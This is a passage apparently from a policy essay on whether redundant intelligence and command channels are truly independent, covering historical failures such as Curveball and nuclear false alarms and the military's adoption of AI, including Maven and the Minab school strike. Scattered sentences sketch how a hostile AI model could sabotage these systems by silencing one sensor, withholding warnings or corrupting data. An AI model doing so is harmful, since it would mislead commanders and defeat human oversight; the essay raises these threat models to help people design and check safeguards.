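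The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* illustrates most of this. NASA kept flying with rubber seals it knew were eroding, partly because each had a second seal behind it. On a cold morning in January 1986, both seals stiffened. Shared responsibility failed in a similar way over northern Iraq in April 1994, when an American fighter pilot mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones. He asked his wingman to confirm and took an ambiguous reply as a yes. A radar plane's crew had been tracking the helicopters but did not intervene, and 26 people died.

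Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that these effects are real but notes, as Sagan himself acknowledged, that they do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared error.

The beta-factor formula gives some idea of when Landau's case holds. Suppose one diligent channel that passes 5 per cent of false reports is replaced with three that have grown careless because there are three of them. If their failures are independent, each can pass up to 37 per cent of false reports before the three together do worse than the one. If half their failures share a cause, the limit is only about 10 per cent. Landau's case therefore allows for much more carelessness when the channels are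 really separate.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same strike appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's reserve command post. All four took their data from NORAD's computers, and someone had mistakenly fed a training scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded that the alarm was false.

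The next false alarm came on 3 June 1980 and recurred three days later. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar began replacing the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no attack.

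Both alarms began with a precaution, an exercise in one case and a line test in the other, as Sagan's argument would suggest. Officers found the error each time because they could reach the sensors by a route that bypassed the faulty equipment. The 1980 figures were also easy to doubt because they made no sense. A deceiver would have made the screens agree with one another, as the training scenario did.

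The United States seeks to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and several minutes later ground radars detect the missiles. Light that causes a false alarm in a satellite should not affect a radar. In 1960 the rising moon caused a false alarm at an American radar in Greenland, but it would not have looked like a missile launch to an infrared satellite. On physical grounds alone, β for these two channels must be close to zero, but they can still share the computers, communications and people that bring their reports together.

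Under this rule, a false alarm gets through only if both sensors are wrong, but a real attack goes unconfirmed if either sensor misses it. If each sensor independently misses one attack in twenty, the pair will fail to confirm almost one in ten. A hostile AI would therefore have to corrupt both channels to start a war with a false alarm, but it could hide a real attack by silencing just one.

Stanislav Petrov had only one channel when he dismissed the Soviet satellite warning of 1983. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm, and ground radar could not confirm or rule out an attack for several more minutes. He knew the satellite system was new, and he thought an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. His judgment was an independent check of sorts, but a deceiver who knew how he reasoned would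 have faked an attack large enough to seem plausible to him.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worries more about the systems around them, such as intelligence sensors and planning software, whose errors could spread from one to the next. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they believe about a crisis. Even if a satellite and a radar are independent, a president could be relying on intelligence prepared by a single model to interpret both. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would at least show where those assessments might have a shared source of error.

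### Rivals who read the same files

In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. At the board's urging, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outsiders examine the same secret material as the agency's analysts. Two panels studied technical questions about air defence and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

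The criticism was partly justified. But the organisers had picked members who already took a pessimistic view of Moscow, and a Senate subcommittee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. The panel's forecast for the Backfire bomber was roughly double the real number. When Team B found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. An investigator who reasoned this way about hostile AI would suspect it in every network that showed no sign of it.

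Both teams also worked from the same intercepts and photographs. A rival reading of the evidence can expose a bad assumption, but if someone has forged the photographs, both teams are relying on forgeries.

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a small permanent unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit is often known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's papers go straight to the director and the main decision-makers, so a middle manager cannot block them. The weakness is that readers know disagreement is the unit's job. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that groups think more broadly when a dissenter believes what she says than when she has been assigned the role. The unit existed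 before 7 October 2023 but did not prevent that day's surprise attack. Sincere dissent from a separate agency can also fail, as the State Department's did over Iraq's weapons in 2002.

### One platform or one master

Two agencies that distrust each other may still search their files with the same AI platform. Each may catch weak arguments or overconfident conclusions in the other's work, but both would miss a report that the platform left out of their search results.

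People do not automatically adopt a model's errors. Spiro studied how forecasts on the website Metaculus changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. After accounting for the forecasters' general movement towards the truth, he found no clear evidence that they had moved towards the models' predictions. The test was weak, with about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and could read the news for themselves, unlike an analyst who depends on software to choose which pictures to open.

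Even if agencies buy their AI from separate vendors, they still answer to the same president. On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The CIA (2026) stated that they did not meet its standards of analysis and "failed to be independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the board that had pressed for Team B, had selected them from hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed. The agency released redacted versions of three, on women in white extremist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas) reports that one dates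 from each of the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence".

Critics drew the opposite conclusion. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that a politically appointed body appeared to be dictating which analysis was acceptable. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the report on extremist women, arguing that it anticipated the case of Dallas Humber, an American propagandist who received a 30-year sentence in 2025 for soliciting hate crimes and murder. He adds that former officials who read the three reports saw no bias or shoddy work, only the priorities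 of past administrations. That partly supports the CIA's case, because choosing subjects to suit an administration is also a form of political influence. Outsiders cannot judge the other 16 products because the agency has not released them.

The retractions may matter less than what analysts learn from them. Stabile also recalls that in May 2025 the director of national intelligence fired the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council after it reportedly contradicted the administration about Venezuela. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. If that is right, the same fear could lead analysts in 18 organisations to leave out the same unwelcome finding separately, and a reader would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

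AI could make such pressure more uniform. If the CIA's leaders changed their minds about what the agency's standards require, the tools Ellis wants for checking drafts could apply the new view to every draft on the same day. Human editors would apply it unevenly, and some would argue. Landau's separate branches offer some protection, since Warner does not work for the president and could object in public. But his committee depends on the agencies for most of the secret information it would need to catch their errors.

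## How far AI has entered intelligence and command since 2017

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone ever watching the footage. In 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Bob Work, set up a task force to have software review the footage first. Its Project Maven was in operational use by early 2018, according to Breaking Defense. Maven's models marked objects in the video, and analysts decided whether the marks were right. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

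Nine years later, soldiers use the platform that grew out of this project to find a target, choose a weapon and order the strike. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the officials who run it and the company that sells it, so their claims should be read with some caution.

AI in an intelligence or command system can tell people what is there, recommend what they should do, or act without anyone approving the specific step. A hostile AI could do damage in any of these roles, but people have fewer chances to stop one that acts.

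### From marked video to strike orders

The fullest public account of Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform, is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The system first combines data feeds, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and the number has grown since. Analysts used to collect such material from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

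Maven brings its information together on one map. Computer-vision models search the live feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person confirms or rejects the label. Up to this point the AI only informs the user. Once the user selects a target, the AI also recommends how to strike it, using an algorithm that proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks an option, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same feeds.

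Language models came later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Users can now ask Maven questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, says language models can process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts work out an enemy's intentions. A mistake about those intentions is more serious than a misidentified truck, which an analyst can check by looking at it, because it affects how people interpret every detection on the map.

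Palantir's documentation describes one feature that also takes action. It tracks the rules on sharing secrets with allies and automatically sends out intelligence products cleared for release. A misrouted report would not directly kill anyone, but an ally could receive a false report that no American had read.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that finding and striking a target used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next. He puts the number replaced at "six, eight, ten" in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Officials rarely name these systems, but the Army names one, the Command Post Computing Environment, in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Maven is meant to automate its tasks. Much of the old work was tedious, but a person who copied a detection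 into the next system had to look at it.

### 13,000 targets and one school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day, or one every four minutes). That total does not separate the targets Maven found from those already on lists people had drawn up before the war.

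The Army wants to go faster still. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. He also said that a cell of 20 people using Maven had matched a celebrated cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cut in staff that would make returning to manual methods much harder. If those 20 split the 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

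On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. The strike is the most closely investigated error so far in a campaign that used AI for targeting. The Pentagon completed an inquiry, and in July members of Congress demanded that it release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished in late October, so the public account rests on leaks, which changed over time.

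In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they thought the mistake was ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's sources agreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but reviewers who used outdated information and did not compare images would have had little reason to doubt that it was military. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

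Accounts from the summer and autumn are more complicated. Three people told CNN that the platform used to develop targets had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, a US official said the failures went back years and involved several layers. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the inquiry who listed outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as factors, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

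These accounts can all be true. An old record probably described the school as part of a military base, the software passed the record on as a target, and people in a hurry dismissed the warnings and approved the target. Lawfare published an argument that the fault lay in a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and that AI was irrelevant. David Petraeus, the retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but if so, the human decision that is supposed to be the safeguard failed to protect the school.

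Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with Maven, so Minab was a failure of reliability. But it also shows how little a hostile system would have to do. If the database already contained a wrong target, the system could leave the old record uncorrected and withhold the warning, which the software did display in this case. The error at Minab was also unusually easy to discover, because everyone in the town knew that the building was a school. If Maven had overlooked a missile launcher in the desert, there would probably have been no inquiry, because there would have been no bodies.

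The yellow boxes were often wrong. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for AI, and newer models are very likely better. But they show that the military was willing to expand the system despite its errors, on the understanding that people would check its labels.

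### Chatbots, finished reports and the Army's network

The Pentagon uses Maven for intelligence and operations, and GenAI.mil for office work. GenAI.mil is a portal to commercial chatbots that began with Google's Gemini and added models from OpenAI and xAI in August 2026. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.3 million people have used it. Staff use it mostly to get information and draft text, but they can also build agents on it, which the department has authorised to work with its most sensitive unclassified data. The paper points out that the rules against insider threats nearly always refer to "a person", so an agent with the same access as a cleared employee may fall outside them.

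In two intelligence agencies, AI has moved from helping with reports to producing them. NGA's machine-generated products inform their readers, and their label distinguishes between machine interpretation of an image and machine dissemination of the product. Whitworth said that "no human hands" took part in the dissemination. When software disseminates a report, it acts in the limited sense that it determines when a reader receives it. The CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and its first AI-generated report also informs readers. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI coworkers "won’t do the thinking for our analysts", but he also expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of agents (Defense One). The two statements seem hard to reconcile over that period.

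The US Army is replacing its older field networks with Next Generation Command and Control, which links sensors, weapons, AI programs and commanders. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the plan to extend it to I Corps, whose four divisions focus on the Pacific. The network gives commanders information, and programs running on it may recommend actions. It is still quite fragile. During a test in the Mojave Desert in July, the heat affected the hardware so badly that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and some of the new drones at the site weren't connected to the network.

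Anduril, the contractor for the Army's command system, says no single company should control every element of it, and other firms can add their own programs. But all of those programs will draw on Anduril's common data layer, so a fault in that layer would affect them all.

Logistics is further behind. Stanley told Harper's conference audience that "what we're not good at" is connecting supply chains all the way back to the factory. The Iran war exposed the lack of a clear picture of munitions over the next 90 days, and the Pentagon is now adding stocks, readiness and budget data to Maven. AI only provides information here, but a commander deciding whether to fight needs to know both where the enemy is and how much ammunition is left, and Maven may soon supply both. If someone corrupted it, it could keep a force in barracks by either overstating the enemy's strength or understating the ammunition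 left.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in sending reports up the chain through Maven. It has ordered units to file their situation reports through an app in the platform, according to DefenseScoop. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps also made accounts available to authorised personnel at every level from 1 October 2026. A Marine looking at an empty road could independently contradict a false satellite report about it. If the Marine's report also reaches headquarters through Maven, the two channels share a weakness that they did not share when the Marine reported by radio. Marines still have radios, but headquarters may get out of the habit of calling them.

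### Allies and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven without competing bids in six months, one of the fastest purchases in its history, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Nine member states were already using the software. NATO aims to share feeds from drones and other sensors across the alliance. As in the United States, the platform provides information and recommendations. But an ally on the same platform is more likely to repeat an American mistake than an ally with its own system, which may notice it.

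According to the encyclopaedia entry *Project Maven*, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025, worth up to £750 million over five years, to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting. The AI's stated purpose is to inform and recommend. The announcement describes what the two parties hope to develop, so it is weak evidence of what British officers use today.

Israel has used AI to recommend targets on a large scale. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), five people said that the Israeli and American militaries were both running operations on Maven during the Iran war. By 11 March Israel had struck 3,400 targets and the United States 5,500. Israel also has its own systems, including Lavender, which the magazine +972 described in 2024 as scoring Palestinians in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Intelligence officers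 told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked every target independently.

Ukraine's command software, Delta, informs its users by putting drone video, satellite images and other reports on a shared map. In some Ukrainian drones, AI also takes action, but only in a narrow role. A pilot picks the target, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. Ukrainian developers are wary of going further. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

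China's armed forces write a great deal about "intelligentised" warfare, but there is little evidence of what their commanders use. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, had adapted an openly available model from the American company Meta to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. This was a research project, and the model was meant to inform and recommend. No public evidence shows whether any Chinese headquarters depends on such a model.

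### What a user count leaves out

Whitworth reported 20,000 active users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September. These figures fit Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, a rate at which 20,000 would have become about 50,000 by January and about 127,000 by September. However, the two men's figures may not be comparable, because Whitworth was referring to NGA Maven, the tool for analysing images, and Mazol to the wider platform.

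Even a perfect count of users would treat someone who logged in once for a training course the same as someone who plans strikes on Maven every day. The count can also include people who use AI because they were ordered to. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said staff may not bring a product into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Those staff all count as users, though they could presumably still write the product without AI.

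Another official complained of the opposite problem, saying that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil the official could not build agents, connect other programs or use the AI inside an email inbox. This is hard to reconcile with the agents that Pistillo and colleagues describe, or with the Navy's photographs of sailors learning to build them in July. Perhaps the tools had reached only some offices. Maven's spread may be uneven as well. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), sources said the Pentagon had disclosed very little progress in getting beyond fragmented deployments. These complaints come from a handful of anonymous people, but such people have less reason to exaggerate than an official defending a budget request of more than $1.5 billion.

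So user counts probably overstate how much most users rely on AI. They can also understate dependence, because the people most affected may not be users. If 20 people in a targeting cell choose targets on Maven, thousands of pilots, sailors and mechanics act on the result without having an account.

A better measure would be how much worse the work gets when the AI is removed, and for how long. The Pentagon nearly ran this test in 2026, for reasons unrelated to safety.

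### Taking one model out

The armed forces had been using Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and every language feature in Maven ran on Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

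On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the next day the Iran war began with Claude still running inside Maven. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later his department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion. That deadline fell on 2 September.

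The department missed the deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched "months ago". In the spring Michael had explained the delay by saying that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't simply turn on other models, because classified systems take so much work to integrate. By September he was calling it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", whoever had made it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an April report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, despite the ban.

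An optimist could find this reassuring. The Pentagon replaced the only language model in its main targeting platform in the middle of a war, and nobody has said that the change hurt it on the battlefield. Michael says Maven's users like the newer ChatGPT much better and find xAI's Grok far faster. Claude also did only part of the platform's work. Officials told The New York Times that it did not directly create targets. The computer-vision models that draw the yellow boxes stayed in place.

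But the old model kept running while engineers installed the new ones. The episode therefore shows how long replacement takes, which was somewhere between a few weeks and six months for Maven and more than six months for the slowest systems. It does not show how well the forces would have worked immediately after losing Claude. A state that discovered a hostile model in its command system would have to either switch it off at once, with nothing ready to take over, or keep relying on a system it knew was working against it. The episode also did not test whether a state could detect a hostile model, because Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

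The courts disagree about whether those restrictions made Claude a danger. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record supporting the government's actions "slim". Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her ruling remains in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

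The appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under a separate procurement law, instead ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in limits and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, ABC News reports, she thought that a company which openly and honestly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

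During the oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is a reasonable worry about software in a state's chain of command, and it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

### What several suppliers can fix

"Never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model," Michael promised. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Having several suppliers deals well with the Pentagon's actual problem, which was dependence on one model. If a company refuses a contract term, goes bankrupt or falls behind its competitors, the Pentagon can switch to another model that is already installed and approved, perhaps in days instead of months. This also protects against an outage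 at one vendor and would let a government switch off a suspect model much sooner.

Using several suppliers does less against a hostile model that nobody suspects. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier's model has a 2 per cent chance of hidden tampering, independently of the others. With one supplier, the chance that the government is running a corrupted model is 2 per cent. With four, the chance that it is running at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8 per cent. If the four divide the work equally, each corrupted model can spoil only a quarter of it, so the expected share of spoiled work is still 2 per cent. The government is more likely to have some of its work spoiled, but much less likely to have all of it spoiled. That is probably an improvement, but it doesn't make any single report more trustworthy.

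A second model makes a report more trustworthy only if it checks the first one's work. Michael describes people choosing among models for their different strengths, "depending on the mission". In March he said that Claude was good at code and that Gemini had advantages for robotics. Four models used this way don't check each other's work. Even if they did, they would catch fewer errors than their number suggests, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

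All of these models also reach Maven's users through Palantir. The company says its software works with any model, and the replacement of Claude supports that claim. But the models all share Palantir's platform and the databases underneath it, so a stale record like the one for the school in Minab would reach ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini alike. The platform would surely be much harder to replace than a model, since it has already absorbed most of a dozen older systems. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg committed the Pentagon further to Maven, ordering that it become a permanent programme with its own funding by the end of September.

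If Maven came under suspicion, someone would need the authority to suspend it. Responsibility for the platform moved from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office in the spring of 2026, and an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, became its director that summer. By November she had reportedly left the post. The office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed most of its leadership from its website, and spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running Maven (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). People inside the department presumably know, but a member of Congress or an allied officer who noticed something wrong with Maven's reports might have trouble finding out whom to call.

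## What the inquiries into Iraq's weapons found about single sources

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, a crucial informant codenamed Curveball said that Iraq was producing germs for weapons in mobile laboratories. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Several CIA officers suspected that he was making things up and told colleagues and superiors, but the warning never reached the secretary of state, Colin Powell, who went on to repeat Curveball's story to the United Nations. After the invasion, investigators found neither the laboratories nor any stocks of biological weapons.

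Three official inquiries reconstructed how his story had travelled as far as it did. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. A British review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, also reported in 2004. The fullest account is the *Case Study* published in March 2005 by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The investigators in all three inquiries knew the answer before they started, which makes the missed warnings look clearer than they can have been at the time.

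### Who had met Curveball

Curveball told his story to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The BND would not let Americans question him, saying that he refused to talk to them and spoke no English, though he gave his account in English and Arabic. The Germans translated it, and the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that deals with human sources, translated it back into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service sent out almost 100 of his reports. Nobody there tried to find out whether he was telling the truth. One official told the WMD Commission that the service was just a "conduit" and that judging the reports was the analysts' job.

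The CIA's weapons analysts found the reports detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed. Those are reasonable tests of a story, but they can't show whether the source witnessed what they described.

Only one American official met Curveball before the war, a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA who went in May 2000 to check whether he showed signs of exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the specialist noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. He mentioned his concerns to CIA analysts, but they went no further for almost three years. On 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech, the specialist read a draft of it and set out his doubts in an email. The official who received the email replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

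Other warnings also had little effect. In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The CIA shared this with its own biological weapons analysts but with nobody outside the agency. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that the mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts dismissed this evidence and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

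In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment. In it they expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Of the four sources, Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. The DIA had declared one of the others, a defector, a fabricator in May. It had circulated a warning about him but never recalled his report, so analysts had to remember that the warning applied to it. By July they were using the report again.

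The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his designs would work, but most readers would have taken it as a judgment of the man himself.

Around the time of the estimate, a CIA division chief had lunch with a German intelligence representative and asked to see Curveball. The German replied that it would be a waste of time because Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The division chief says he passed this on to three offices, but he thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence. He told the WMD Commission that he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The analysts knew that the agency had little evidence besides Curveball's, but they trusted him.

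The two sides met on 19 December. One of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the CIA should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that other evidence corroborated his reports. The subordinate pointed out that this evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The aide who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master of the case" and played down the doubts in his summary.

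The division chief says he crossed Curveball's material out of a draft of Powell's speech, warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and raised the subject with the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember the meeting, and Tenet said the call did not touch on Curveball. The WMD Commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form. It also noted that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, although he had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims. The National Security Archive traces the biological weapons claim in his speech through the CIA to Curveball.

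The CIA did not question Curveball directly until March 2004, a year after the invasion. He couldn't explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said mobile weapons laboratories had used. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, the year he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

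The Butler review adds that some of the error may have arisen as the source's account was passed on. According to The Independent, the review found that his account, if correctly reported, would not have supported the British judgment that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent. If British officers had been able to talk to him from 2000, the main evidence for that judgment would not have existed.

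The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (2004) records that Butler also criticised an "over-reliance" on questionable human sources more generally. The Chilcot inquiry (2016) later described one such source, who told MI6 in September 2002 about chemical agents in glass containers. Someone eventually pointed out that the details resembled the Hollywood film *The Rock*. By February 2003 MI6 had concluded that the source was lying, but it did not tell the prime minister's office.

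### Why two dissents changed so little

The doubts about Curveball stayed mostly inside the CIA. On Iraq's nuclear programme, by contrast, the doubters got their objections into the estimate itself.

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a large number of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the DIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, replied that the tubes could be used in centrifuges but were poorly suited to them, and were more likely to be for artillery rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed. The two departments were right. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

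So rival agencies found the error, as advocates of overlapping agencies would hope. But the estimate still stated, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The inquiries suggest several reasons for this.

The estimate reported what "most agencies" believed, which gave every agency the same weight. A senior official complained to the WMD Commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department on a nuclear question.

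The CIA also thought it had expert confirmation from a separate agency. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket because they had not looked them up. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001.

The Energy Department then weakened its own dissent by accepting the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the tubes as evidence. It did so partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA relied on the tubes and gave the African reports little weight. The two agencies were recorded as agreeing, for contradictory reasons, which left INR alone in rejecting the main judgment. An Energy Department analyst told the WMD Commission that the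 department "didn’t want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme. The analyst denied any political pressure, and neither American inquiry found that pressure had altered the judgments, but the remark suggests that analysts may have held back without being told to.

Above all, the majority had stopped treating the question as open. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called it a cover story. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency turned the idea down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that collectors also tended to assume that any source who denied the weapons existed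 was lying or ignorant.

### Counting one source as three

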